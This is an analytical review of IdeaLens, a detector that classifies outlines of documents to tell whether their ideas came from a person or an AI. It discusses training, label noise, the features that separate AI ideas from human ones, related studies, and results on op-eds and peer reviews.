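Such slips seem minor overall. The researchers compared texts by *cosine similarity*, a score that is near 1 when a language model represents two texts in nearly the same way. Outlines scored 0.93 on average against their own paraphrases and 0.39 against the paraphrase of another document with the same label and format. A score as high as 0.93 shows that the subject and most of the points survived, but it would probably not reveal that a "may" had turned into a "will".

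### Training, and ProseLens as the control

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, a language model from the chipmaker Nvidia that has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. They trained it on each document once. The model receives the outline, with one item per line and the item's role in brackets, and answers "human" or "ai". P(AI) is the probability it gives to "ai".

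The researchers set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on the 80,000 human-labelled documents, 10,000 from each format. The threshold is a P(AI) of 86.3% for IdeaLens and 39.5% for ProseLens, the researchers' control model, so ProseLens flags some documents with a P(AI) below 50%. Since the same P(AI) can mean quite different things in two detectors, the results are easier to compare at a matched false positive rate.

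However, IdeaLens flagged 2.6%, not 1%, of the roughly 24,600 human-labelled documents in the test set, which come from the same web collection. The researchers don't explain the difference.

If IdeaLens and Pangram treat polished text differently, the cause could be IdeaLens's use of outlines, its Nvidia base model or its training documents. To isolate the effect of the outlines, the researchers trained a second model, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels, base model and settings. The only other change was to the prompt's description of the input.

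In 12 evaluations on documents with human ideas in AI prose, IdeaLens wrongly flagged an average of 5.3% of the documents and ProseLens flagged 49.3%. Of the 50 stories that people wrote from AI outlines, IdeaLens flagged 68% and ProseLens flagged none. ProseLens is better at detecting fully AI-generated documents, catching 98.9% of them compared with 91.1% for IdeaLens. The outline leaves out information that is useful whenever the words and the ideas have the same source.

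The researchers also built a smaller pair of models on a language model called ModernBERT. These showed the same pattern on human ideas in AI prose, with 6.5% for outlines and 38.1% for full text, so the advantage doesn't depend on Nvidia's model. It also doesn't seem to depend much on Gemini, which helps IdeaLens but not ProseLens by deciding what goes into an outline. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 models write the outlines instead, 98.8% of 1,874 verdicts stayed the same. Any capable LLM may work, although the researchers tried only proprietary ones.

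### The verdict on the op-ed

IdeaLens flagged Druckenmiller's column with a P(AI) of 98.3%, above the threshold of 86.3%. Rajendhran and colleagues report this in a footnote and warn that it is not direct evidence of the writing process. Their ethics statement adds that nobody should treat such predictions alone as conclusive evidence of AI use.

The 98.3% is IdeaLens's estimate of how likely Pangram 3.3.2 would be to label a document with this outline AI if the only other option were human. It is not the probability that a chatbot came up with the argument. The training data had no mixed documents, and IdeaLens has no verdict for a column that combines a person's ideas with a chatbot's, as this one may.

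The score would also vary a little if someone ran the column again, because Gemini doesn't write the same outline each time. To measure this effect, the researchers had Gemini outline 400 documents from other collections five times each. The verdict stayed the same all five times for 94% of the 200 documents sampled at random, but for only 52.5% of the 200 with scores close to the threshold.

The op-ed scored well above the threshold. Its P(AI) of 98.3% is equivalent to odds of about 58 to 1 in favour of AI, roughly nine times the threshold odds of about 6 to 1. Among documents whose odds averaged more than about seven times the threshold, only 3% changed verdict in any of the five runs. IdeaLens would therefore probably flag the op-ed again from a new outline, but it could be wrong each time.

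### Costs

Most of the money went on preparing the data:

| Stage | Cost |
|---|---|
| Finding the discourse roles | $116 |
| Writing about a million outlines | $40,255 |
| Paraphrasing them | $26,173 |
| Training IdeaLens | $354 |
| Training ProseLens | $710 |
| Total | $67,608 |

The researchers calculated the outline and paraphrase costs from their own usage records, but a check against some of the invoices suggests that these two stages may have cost as much as $78,437. Even so, the price per document was 7 or 8 cents, about half of HART's cost per text. The documents are also real ones from the web rather than simulated collaborations. The total excludes Pangram's labels, which came with WildAI.

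IdeaLens scores a new document in three steps. Gemini 3.7 Flash first assigns the document to one of 24 formats, and only documents in the eight formats that IdeaLens supports continue. Gemini then writes the outline, and IdeaLens scores it. Scoring a document of about 1,050 words costs about 6 cents at standard prices, or 2 cents in bulk with every discount. Google's published prices for Gemini will double on 1 January 2027.

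Nearly all of that cost comes from making the outline. ProseLens, which doesn't use one, costs about a twentieth of a cent per document. IdeaLens can also score full text directly, although it wasn't trained on any, and it detects an even larger share of fully AI-generated documents that way (96.1%). But it flags only 3 of the 50 human-written stories with AI plots, compared with 34 when it is given outlines. Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that the full text exposes more of the details that the human writers added. The outline is worth paying for, at least for that kind of document. Making it also requires sending the whole text to Google or another LLM provider, which could be a problem with a confidential manuscript.

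### How much of the style is gone

To test whether the outlines still revealed the writing style, the researchers ran Pangram 4 on 1,000 test documents, then on the first outlines of those documents, then on the paraphrased outlines. Pangram 3.3.2 had labeled half the documents as human and half as AI. In this test, P(AI) for Pangram 4 is the AI-written fraction of the text plus half the AI-assisted fraction.

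| Detector and input | Average P(AI), human label | Average P(AI), AI label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4, full document | 1.2% | 68.3% | 0.935 |
| Pangram 4, first outline | 59.1% | 92.3% | 0.878 |
| Pangram 4, paraphrased outline | 84.8% | 98.1% | 0.733 |
| IdeaLens, paraphrased outline | 4.9% | 96.7% | 0.995 |

After the paraphrase, Pangram 4 rated almost every human document as AI, which is correct about the prose because an LLM wrote the outlines. IdeaLens separated the outlines of human documents from those of AI documents almost perfectly, so it must use something that Pangram 4 mostly doesn't detect.

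However, an AUROC of 0.733 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Some traces of the original wording may have survived, or Pangram 4 may respond partly to content, which it could have learned to do if its training texts differed in content as well as style. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The result rules out the obvious shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the paraphrased outlines are free of style that IdeaLens could detect. Pangram 4 was trained to recognise AI prose in ordinary documents. IdeaLens was trained on 842,301 paraphrased outlines, so it could have learned to detect faint traces in them that a general prose detector would miss.

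Better evidence comes from changing a document's wording and checking whether the verdict changes. The researchers had 2,494 documents paraphrased sentence by sentence before Gemini outlined them, and 98.6% of IdeaLens's verdicts stayed the same. In another collection, OpAI-Bench, an AI edits human drafts eight times in a row until it has replaced almost every word. IdeaLens flagged 0.3% of the original drafts and at most 0.6% of any later version, while Pangram 4 went from 0% to 48.5%. If the outlines preserved much of the AI's style, IdeaLens should have flagged more of the late versions.

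Translation had little effect on IdeaLens either. The researchers translated 3,594 documents from 24 languages into English and scored both versions. Of the documents that an AI had written from only a topic, IdeaLens flagged 95.1% in the original language and 94.2% in English. ProseLens's detection rate rose from 74.7% to 98.2%, because it is bad at recognising AI prose in languages such as Amharic and Sinhala.

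The paraphrase deliberately keeps names, although they are a surface feature. AI-written stories often have characters called Mara and towns called Bellweather, and people who wrote stories from AI outlines mostly kept the names they were given. Choosing a name is technically part of deciding what to say, but an accusation of AI use shouldn't depend on it. When the researchers replaced these names with random American names and cities, IdeaLens's average P(AI) fell from 79.8% to 69.4%, so most of the score remained.

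### How good the labels are

Wrong labels would limit IdeaLens's usefulness even if the outlines were perfect. Pangram labels a document by whether a person or an AI wrote the words, and the researchers assume that the writer also had the ideas. If a person writes up a chatbot's argument, Pangram should label the document human, and IdeaLens then learns to associate AI ideas with the human label.

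The opposite error is probably more common. Pangram labelled nearly all the peer reviews that an LLM had expanded from key points "AI", so if a blogger gives a chatbot a page of detailed notes, the resulting post probably enters the training data as an example of AI ideas. Polishing should do less harm. Pangram labelled most polished reviews "human", which is right about the ideas, and most of the others "mixed", which would have kept them out of the training data. When Pangram introduced version 3.0, it noted that if an AI rewords a person's draft, the meaning and ideas still come from the draft.

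A classifier can tolerate many random errors in its training labels. If 5% of the outlines of a certain kind are mislabeled, it can at best predict the right label with 95% confidence, which still gives the correct verdict. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the classifier learns the pattern. For example, if small businesses usually write their own notes and have a chatbot turn them into web pages, Pangram would label most of those pages AI, and IdeaLens would learn to classify the businesses' own ideas as AI ideas.

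One of the researchers' tests suggests how many labels may be wrong. To build IdeaShift, a set of AI documents that follow plans of varying detail, they started with 500 web documents from the test set. An older version of Pangram had labelled 263 of these as AI and 237 as human. Pangram 4 flagged only 73.4% of the 263 as AI, so the two versions differed on about 70 documents. Of the 237 labelled human, Pangram 4 flagged one.

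Few of the 70 are likely to be entirely human. Suppose that only one web page in ten is AI-written and that Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flags 0.05% of human pages, which is more than Masrour and colleagues report for most types of text. Then only about one of the 263 documents would be a false positive. Web pages are less tidy than test sets, and the developers advise removing headers, footers and other formatting before using the detector, so the real number could be higher, but it would have to be far higher to reach 70.

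A more plausible explanation is that many of these pages are partly human. According to Glickenhaus and colleagues, Pangram 4 is better than its predecessor at finding the boundaries between human and AI passages. Across the 500 AI-labelled documents in the paraphrase test, it classified an average of 31.7% of each document as human. The older version may have missed such passages. Pangram (2026) reported that version 3.3 was much less likely than the previous model to misclassify segments near the end of long AI documents as human, an error that sometimes caused those documents to be labelled mixed. This change should have corrected many labels, but it might also have caused some pages with human-written endings to be labelled fully AI, and the researchers would then have wrongly kept them.

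The third possibility is that the labels are right and Pangram 4 missed the AI text. Its reported miss rate of 0.34% would mean about one miss among the 263 pages, but it did much worse in the IdeaLens tests on AI-written peer reviews from the Sem-Detect project, where it detected only 75.7% and ProseLens detected all of them. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) found that Pangram 4.1, a slightly later version, detected 96.7% of fully AI documents. When GPT-5.6 models wrote new documents from plans of the same 263 web pages, Pangram 4 flagged at least 99.2% of them at every level of detail, so it can detect AI text on these subjects. But the original pages could come from other models, and people may have edited them.

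Some of the labels are probably wrong, and Pangram 4 probably also missed some AI text, but nobody knows the proportions. IdeaLens flagged 98.1% of the 263 documents and ProseLens flagged all of them, but these results don't help because both were trained on Pangram 3.3.2's labels. Measuring the proportions would require documents from the web with a known history.

The human labels may be less reliable than Pangram 4's agreement with them suggests. IdeaLens flagged 2.6% of the human-labelled documents in the test set, which are from 2024 to 2026. On about 10,000 web pages from April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, it flagged 0.01%, or one page. Rajendhran and colleagues think some of the recent documents are likely AI-written despite their human label. If so, some of the apparent false positives are correct, and mislabelled AI documents pushed the 86.3% threshold higher than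 it needs to be. But the web has changed in other ways since 2019. People who read chatbot output every day may also have started to make the same points as chatbots, in which case IdeaLens would be wrong to flag their writing.

Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much label noise affects IdeaLens or try to reduce it. One partial check would be to retrain it on only the documents where Pangram 3.3.2 and Pangram 4 agree. The outlines already exist and training costs about $354, so the main expense would be running Pangram 4 on some 472,000 AI-labelled training documents. This filtering would remove many pages that mix human and AI prose, but not pages that a chatbot wrote from somebody's detailed notes, because both versions of Pangram would correctly classify that prose as AI.

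## What marks an idea as AI-generated

IdeaLens gives a score without reasons. To find out which parts of an outline affect the score, Rajendhran and colleagues removed or scrambled one part at a time in the outlines of 2,500 test documents and rescored them. They compared the results by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also reset the threshold for each altered version to target a 1% false positive rate.

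| What IdeaLens received | AUROC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full outline | 0.995 | 94.7% | 2.2% |
| Content without roles | 0.993 | 93.2% | 2.3% |
| Items in random order | 0.993 | 90.5% | 1.9% |
| Roles without content | 0.601 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Each item alone, then averaged | 0.972 | 60.1% | 1.2% |

IdeaLens relies mainly on the content of the items. It depends little on the role labels, and shuffling the items lowers its detection score by about four points.

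The 0.601 understates how informative structure is, because IdeaLens had never been trained on outlines without content. ModernBERT, a smaller model trained only on the roles, reached 0.913, though it caught only 39.0% of AI documents at a false positive rate of 1.5%. So AI and human documents differ in how they are organised. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found such a difference in opinion essays, where LLMs moved from supporting points to a proposal more than twice as often as people did. IdeaLens probably doesn't need the role labels because most of them can be inferred from the content. For example, an item that urges policymakers to restrict bond purchases is obviously a recommendation.

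The last row of the table shows that a single item of about 30 words carries some information about its source, but IdeaLens is accurate at a strict threshold only when it has the whole outline. This matters here because the researchers based their description of AI ideas on single items.

### From 90,000 items to 79 features

The researchers used IdeaLens to score individual outline items from its test documents. They took the 5,000 items with the most AI-like scores and the 5,000 with the most human-like scores from each of the eight formats and from a ninth group that mixed the formats, for 90,000 items in total. Each role appeared equally often on both sides, so that having more recommendations on one side, for example, would not be mistaken for a difference in ideas.

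GPT-5.6 Sol then read the two sides of each group and proposed 207 features in total that separated them. A second OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, merged the duplicates and kept features that had come up in several groups. That left 79 features, of which 37 should point to a human and 42 to an AI.

To check the list, the researchers took 13,616 items from 800 other documents, half labeled human and half labeled AI. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated every item on every feature, usually on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or more counted as having the feature. For each feature, the researchers then calculated the chance that IdeaLens gives an item with the feature a more human-like score than an item of the same format without it. A result of 0.5 means the feature makes no difference. For 64 of the 79 features, the result was clearly on the predicted side of 0.5. For 14 it was too close to 0.5 to tell, and for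 one it was on the wrong side. The human features matched the prediction more often (36 of 37) than the AI features (28 of 42).

None of these features is strong evidence alone. Among those found in more than 1.5% of items, the strongest sign of a human was giving someone credit only for their own part (0.68). The strongest sign of an AI was promising every benefit at once (0.27), which appeared in only 2.4% of items. Checkable claims also suggest a human (0.66), but 84.8% of all items contain one. If about half the items came from AI documents, at least 70% of AI items must contain one too.

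The features describe IdeaLens's scores rather than authorship, so if IdeaLens wrongly treats some habit as a sign of AI, the analysis will list it as one. On these web documents, IdeaLens's scores agree closely with Pangram's labels, so the features are probably informative about real AI pages too, but they also reflect the errors of both programs.

AI models also did all the reading. The prompt described the two groups to GPT-5.6 Sol as items from human and AI sources, although the researchers had chosen them by score. This may have encouraged the model to repeat familiar complaints about AI writing. The check on new items partly guards against this, since a feature with no basis beyond those complaints should have scored near 0.5.

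A second rater, GPT-5.6 Luna, confirmed 60 features, and the two raters never clearly disagreed about which way a feature pointed. They agreed much less about individual items. Their ratings were identical in 90.0% of all cases, but this includes the 85.6% in which both gave a zero. When at least one gave a rating above zero, the two ratings matched only about 31% of the time. The list is therefore decent evidence of broad tendencies but a poor guide to any particular paragraph.

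### The four differences

Rajendhran and colleagues sum up the features as four differences, which cover at most 48 of the 79. Their examples, shortened here, come from the paraphrased outlines:

| Difference | From a human document | From an AI document |
|---|---|---|
| Details that matter to the point, or details that fit anything | A camera's battery and memory card are out of reach while it is on a tripod | A speaker has a pared-down look, premium sound and simple controls |
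| Specifics that a reader can use, or specifics for show | A shop made 700 yuan in ten days, over twice the most that the prizes should cost | Software teams should handle obstacles with preparation, training, risk reduction and Agile methods |
| Claims with limits, or claims beyond the evidence | A new fleet should enter service in mid-2022, starting from Montreal | The 2025 Kia K4 will leave a permanent legacy |
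| Costs kept, or costs erased | A dog owner will try only for the first level of a certificate, because the nearest training site is 250 miles away | The M3 MacBook Air has an ideal balance of power, battery life, build and software |

The second difference is the least obvious. "Agile" is a real method of managing software projects, so a program that counted technical terms would rate that advice as specific, but a team that followed it would not know what to do. The 700 yuan is informative because the writer compares it with the cost of the prizes. This second difference also had the weakest support of the four in the check, with 12 of 16 features confirmed, compared with 31 of 32 for the other three combined.

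All four AI examples read like advertising or corporate advice, and people wrote plenty of both before chatbots existed. The researchers compared items only within a format, which reduces this problem. But "user reviews" could include both a buyer's complaint and a shop's sales copy, so some of the contrast may come from differences between buyers and sellers.

One of the strongest features on the human side is "details that serve no purpose", at 0.66. An editor would cut many of these details, so the human features are not all marks of good writing.

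### How AI ideas differ in other studies

Several groups have compared human and AI ideas without using IdeaLens, although two of the closest studies share authors with it. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) took 10,272 human short stories from published anthologies, worked out a premise for each, and had five LLMs write their own stories from it. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also rated every story on 304 features. A classifier using only the 257 features on things such as plot, character and time separated human from AI stories with an F1 score of 93.2. Adding the style features raised the score only to 96.0.

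The AI stories explained their themes more openly, kept to a single tidy plot and more often had the protagonist's choices determine the ending. The human stories jumped around in time, referred to other works by name and left their protagonists' choices more morally ambiguous. If anything, the AI stories were too explicit rather than too vague. The comparison is a little weaker because the LLM rated the stories from their full text, so the wording may have swayed its ratings, and because authors who get into anthologies are not typical writers.

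Kim and colleagues measured how much AI essays repeat one another. They gave five LLMs the questions from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and compared the answers with 1,039 essays the newspaper had published. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, meaning that no other writer made substantially the same one. Only 3.4% of the LLMs' main arguments were unique. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the anxious pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued that too, but others wrote about religious purification or about how standards of cleanliness differ between cultures.

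Telling the models to vary their answers as widely as possible increased variety. Gemini's main arguments became more varied than the human ones (82% unique), but a typical model still covered only about half of the different arguments people made.

Nobody can see repetition across essays by reading only one, but a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of outlines can learn which points AI documents usually make about a subject. A new document that makes exactly those points will look AI-like to the classifier, however precise its sentences are.

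The four differences include overextended claims, which IdeaLens associates with AI, but Kim and colleagues found that their LLMs hedged. In debates with two clear sides, 63.4% of the AI essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human ones, and the supporting arguments that LLMs kept reusing were general and cautious. The material may explain this, since a debate question encourages more balance than a page about a new car, where praise is expected. A cautious claim can also leave out its conditions. "Screen time may harm some children" doesn't say which children or how much screen time. AI text might omit such conditions in both kinds of material and differ only in tone. Nobody has tested that, so for now overextended claims look like a less general mark of AI ideas than interchangeable details.

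#### Research ideas

AI research ideas follow recognisable patterns. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) used an LLM to extract the main idea of each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, and to identify four to eight earlier papers that each one built on. Nine LLMs then proposed their own ideas based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, sorted all the ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used.

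Between 47.1% and 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model, started from the claim that separate lines of work needed connecting, compared with 12.1% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas and 5.1% of human ones. People were more likely to replace one faulty part of a method, or to separate two things that earlier work had treated as one.

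The experiment's setup partly encourages this result. Anyone given six papers and asked what gap runs across them would naturally connect them, whereas the human researchers may have started from a failed experiment or a puzzling result. The preference persisted with other prompts, but those also started from a bundle of papers.

A philosopher reached a similar conclusion from experience. Marin (2026), in *Recognizing LLM-generated ideas*, lists four signs noticed while reviewing papers for journals:

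- The paper claims a gap in the scholarship so vaguely that nobody could confirm or refute it.
- It doesn't name the works that supposedly fall short.
- It takes two opposing views and offers a slightly modified hybrid as its contribution.
- It depends on a newly invented term or taxonomy that clarifies nothing in the existing debate.

The first two signs resemble IdeaLens's features about checkable claims and traceable sources, and the third is the combining move that Chen, Zhao and Cohan counted. Marin suspected that AI had shaped these papers but could not confirm it. Marin also acknowledges that beginners make all the same mistakes, and considers the signs a good indication of AI only when all four appear together.

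AI also seems less likely than scientists to propose that nothing will happen. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 AI systems on generating hypotheses from the background and central puzzle of recent preprints, and 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated the hypotheses. Scientists seldom hypothesise that a treatment has no effect or that two groups do not differ, but every AI system did so even less often. The paper attributes this to the published literature, which underreports such findings and so gives the models few examples. This is loosely similar to the erased costs in IdeaLens's list, since in both cases the AI leaves out what doesn't work.

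The same study found that hypotheses from ordinary chat models were very alike, while those from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, varied more. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that reasoning narrowed the range of ideas in the two models they tested with and without it. In one of them, Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas about connecting separate work rose from 49.7% to 71.1% when reasoning was switched on. The two results may be compatible, because the first study measured how far apart the ideas were in meaning and the second sorted them by type. A model could propose combining A with B, C with D and E with F, and these ideas could be far apart in meaning but all of the same type.

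The scientists' ratings are also a reason to be careful with AI raters such as those behind the 79 features. No LLM judge's ratings in the study correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or the probability that a hypothesis was true. Checking whether an outline item names a source is much easier than judging novelty, but deciding whether a detail serves a purpose also takes judgement.

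#### Ideas before and after someone tries them

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which was which. The reviewers judged the AI ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. For a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, then collected reviews of the finished projects. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on every measure.

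The measure most relevant to IdeaLens is effectiveness. According to a summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI ideas scored 6.00 for effectiveness as written proposals and 4.13 after someone had tried them, while the human ideas went from 4.83 to 4.78. The study shows that experts overrated the AI ideas on paper, but it doesn't show that those ideas were worse than the human ones, because the final difference was not statistically significant. This is the best outside support for the second of the four differences, since the AI proposals looked usable to specialists until someone tried them. The AI ideas came from 2024 models, and current models may do better.

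An AI-like idea is not necessarily bad. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that LLMs' product ideas were more alike than people's, but better on average and seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. Rewording the human ideas with AI did not meaningfully change whether people wanted to buy the products, so the LLMs' advantage did not come from phrasing. For scientific ideas, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimated that AI proposals had 21.3% less potential impact than human papers that followed up the same work. But it based this estimate on the citations of neighbouring papers, which correlate at only 0.155 with the citations a human paper actually receives.

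### Does IdeaLens only measure vagueness?

The list of AI features includes "could be about anything", "advice that fits any problem" and "a lesson that fits any story", which all describe vague writing by anyone. Perhaps IdeaLens responds to vagueness, and AI text is vaguer than most human text. If so, it would do well on ordinary tests but mistake vague human writing for AI text.

There is a fair amount to support this. "Could be about anything" applies to 21.9% of all the items in the check, which makes it by far the most common of the ten strongest AI features. The 50 stories that people wrote from AI outlines point the same way. IdeaLens labelled 16 of them human, and these were generally stories whose writers had followed the outline but added events or details of an imagined world. Twelve of the 16 had elements of fantasy or speculative fiction. Enough added detail can apparently outweigh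 an AI plot. (In IdeaLens's defence, the additions really were human ideas, so a lower score was partly right.)

Rajendhran and colleagues had GPT-5.6 models write new documents from plans of AI-written web pages, and IdeaLens flagged more than 96% of them, however detailed the plan was. This rules out the explanation that IdeaLens only measures how much information the writing model was given. IdeaLens could still be detecting vagueness, because a detailed plan can consist of 15 vague items. If the original AI page was full of interchangeable advice, a faithful new version of it will be too.

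Human writing from before ChatGPT is better evidence against the objection. IdeaLens flagged one of about 10,000 web pages from 2019. If vagueness alone triggered a flag, and only 1% of those pages were as vague as typical chatbot output, it would have flagged about 100. It also flagged just 0.4% of 3,909 essays by people learning English. Both collections must have contained platitudes. Human platitudes seem to differ from AI ones in some way that IdeaLens detects, possibly because people tend to mix in a stray fact or a personal grievance.

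AI-generated ideas can be distinctive even when they are precise. Chen, Zhao and Cohan had an LLM rate how precisely each research idea identified the problem it would solve, on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas scored 2.60 and those in human papers scored 2.56. Claude's ideas also contained less boilerplate. But about 35% of them would have had to address a different kind of gap for Claude's mix of gaps to match that of the human papers. A detector could therefore recognise AI ideas that aren't vague, though this study can't show that IdeaLens does.

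IdeaLens gave Druckenmiller's column a P(AI) of 98.3%. Whether or not the flag was right, vagueness is a poor explanation for it, because the column's outline includes an unemployment rate of 4.1%, a national debt of $40 trillion, a comparison with British bonds in 2022 and the exact years of an earlier policy. The outline also makes some very confident claims, including that holding down yields guarantees a costlier adjustment later and that governments that defend artificial prices inevitably fail. Those could count as claims beyond the evidence, but opinion columnists have long written like that. If such claims produced the score, IdeaLens is prone to wrongly flagging confident writers as well as vague ones.

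Vagueness is probably a large part of what IdeaLens measures, but not all of it. Nobody has directly shown that IdeaLens can separate a vague human document from an equally vague AI one. A proper test would have people rate documents for specificity without knowing their source, and then measure IdeaLens's errors at each level of specificity. A simpler test could use the existing data to check whether, among only the items that Gemini rated as "could be about anything", IdeaLens still tends to give the AI ones higher scores.

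A detector can only measure traits of the text, because the text carries no record of who thought of what. Its usefulness depends on how reliably those traits indicate an idea's origin among the people whose work someone wants to check.

### A vague person and a specific AI

A low false positive rate overall can hide a high one among vague writers. Suppose that 5% of human authors write in generalities, and that a detector flags 15% of their documents but only 0.1% of everyone else's. Its overall false positive rate is:

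0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.845%

This detector would meet a 1% target but would falsely flag vague authors 150 times as often as others. The numbers are invented, and results on learners' essays suggest that the real gap is smaller for learners. But the same thing could happen to beginners who don't yet know which works to cite, committees that have agreed on a text by removing everything specific, or people describing a project before doing it, who have no failed attempts to report.

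A chatbot given only a topic, such as cameras or software teams, has to fill the page with things that are true of most cameras or teams. An AI agent that has run an experiment has exact figures, a baseline to compare them with and a list of what went wrong, so its report could show most of the features typical of human writing even if every idea in it was the AI's. In Rajendhran and colleagues' tests on AI-written stories, IdeaLens detected 51% to 79% of those by newer models, compared with 97% of those by older ones, but nobody knows whether greater specificity is the reason.

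IdeaLens scores an outline without looking anything up, so it may not distinguish an invented reference with an author, a year and a page number from a real one. A chatbot that makes up precise references could therefore look more human than a person who writes in general terms.

People can also use the published list of features to try to avoid detection, by instructing a chatbot to include a named source, a drawback and a comparison with a rival product in every section. Rajendhran and colleagues tested humanizers and other attacks that mostly change a text's wording, so their results provide little evidence of how well this would work.

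## Nature's report and the evidence on scientific papers

*Nature* covered IdeaLens in October 2026 as a tool for scientific papers, and other outlets framed it in much the same way. The technology outlet DeepTech published *鉴别论文灵感来自AI还是人类，DeepMind科学家找到一种新方法* (2026) on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), with a headline about telling whether a paper's inspiration came from an AI or a person. *Nemcsak a szöveget, a mögötte álló ötleteket is vizsgálja az új MI-detektor*, on the Hungarian-language site mediatica.ro, described a new method for recognising research work made by AI. The developers present the tool more broadly. Their IdeaLens demo page calls it a research demo and invites visitors to try any text.

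According to the 网易 article, Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram, told *Science* that IdeaLens was an entirely new kind of detector and an advance for the field. Spero knows the subject well, and his praise is generous given that IdeaLens beats Pangram's own product at recognising human ideas in AI prose. But he is not an independent judge, because Pangram supplied the training labels and gave the team research credits, and he has written a paper with three of the eight IdeaLens researchers. His reported comments were about the method and did not address how well it works on research papers.

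Scientists have good reason to want such a tool. Richard She ran Pangram on thousands of biomedical articles and found that 12.4% of those from 2025 had at least one passage classified as AI-written, according to NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026). *How do we know if writing is AI?* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found at least one 300-word passage classified this way in almost half of the economics papers on the preprint server arXiv, and in roughly a quarter of working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Almost none of the 2022 papers had one. These figures measure prose, and one heavily polished paragraph could be enough to count a paper, so they can't show how many papers contain AI ideas. A month before IdeaLens came out, Marin complained that reviewers had "zero ways of showing when an LLM introduced its mediocre reasoning".

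*Nature* had already run into the opposite problem when it tried Pangram on an article by Elena Vicario, the director of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers. According to *AI与人* (张, 2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Vicario said that the ideas and the first draft were entirely her own, that an AI polished the text during revision, and that people then edited it again. An older version of Pangram classified the article as 100% AI, and Pangram 4 as 96% AI. If Vicario's account is right, an idea detector should classify the article as human.

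### Academic writing in the training data

Only 71,656 of IdeaLens's training documents, about one in twelve, are academic writing. Half of them have 1,051 words or fewer, and the typical outline has 16 items, or about one for every 65 words. At that rate, an 8,000-word research paper would need an outline of about 120 items. Gemini would have to write an outline either far longer or much coarser than those IdeaLens was usually trained on.

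Rajendhran and colleagues tested IdeaLens on peer reviews, abstracts and research proposals, but their main results include no separate figure for complete research papers, so the false positive rate for an ordinary journal article is an open question.

### Peer reviews

Most of the evidence about science comes from peer reviews. The researchers used the reviews from Saha and colleagues, CoCoNUTS and Sem-Detect, and another collection by Sungduk Yu and colleagues. The table gives the share of reviews that each detector flagged:

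| Collection | Type of review | Number | IdeaLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | AI, basic prompt | 4,920 | 64.8% | 97.8% |
| Saha and colleagues | AI, fuller prompt | 4,530 | 70.9% | 98.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | AI | 8,334 | 73.8% | 94.7% |
| Sem-Detect | AI | 6,767 | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| CoCoNUTS | AI | 1,400 | 92.1% | 96.3% |
| Saha and colleagues | Human, polished by AI | 15,118 | 0.6% | 58.7% |
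| Sem-Detect | Human, rewritten by AI | 12,318 | 8.2% | 77.7% |
| CoCoNUTS | Human, polished by AI | 1,497 | 12.2% | 61.2% |
| CoCoNUTS | Human, translated by AI | 1,493 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

IdeaLens also flagged at most 0.2% of the untouched human reviews in each of these four collections.

IdeaLens caught about 72% of nearly 26,000 AI reviews, well below its 91.1% average detection rate on fully AI documents. Pangram 4 caught more in every collection, and ProseLens, the full-text control model, caught at least 98.6%. A prose detector is the better tool for catching reviewers who upload a paper to a chatbot and submit its output.

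One likely reason for the misses is that a review takes its details from the paper under review, so a chatbot can also name the dataset, the baseline and the missing comparison. IdeaLens associates such specific details with people. Nobody has tested this explanation. Length doesn't explain the misses, because IdeaLens did better on longer AI reviews in Yu's collection (87.8% against 70.1% for those under 500 words) but much worse on longer ones in Sem-Detect (65.7% against 91.7%).

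Humanizers don't seem to help AI reviews evade IdeaLens. It flagged 86.0% of 200 humanized reviews from the basic prompt, a higher share than for the originals, while the share flagged by Pangram 4 fell to 78.5%.

#### Polished reviews

IdeaLens flags far fewer polished human reviews as AI than Pangram 4 does, but the difference is smaller than it looks in the table. In Saha and colleagues' own test, which didn't count "Mixed" as AI, Pangram 3.0 flagged only 3.1% of them. Under the rule that Rajendhran and colleagues use, a review that Pangram 4 labels AI-assisted throughout scores exactly 0.5 and counts as AI. An editor with the full Pangram report would see the "assisted" label. The two tests also used different versions of Pangram, so it isn't clear how much of the increase from 3.1% to 58.7% comes from the counting rule.

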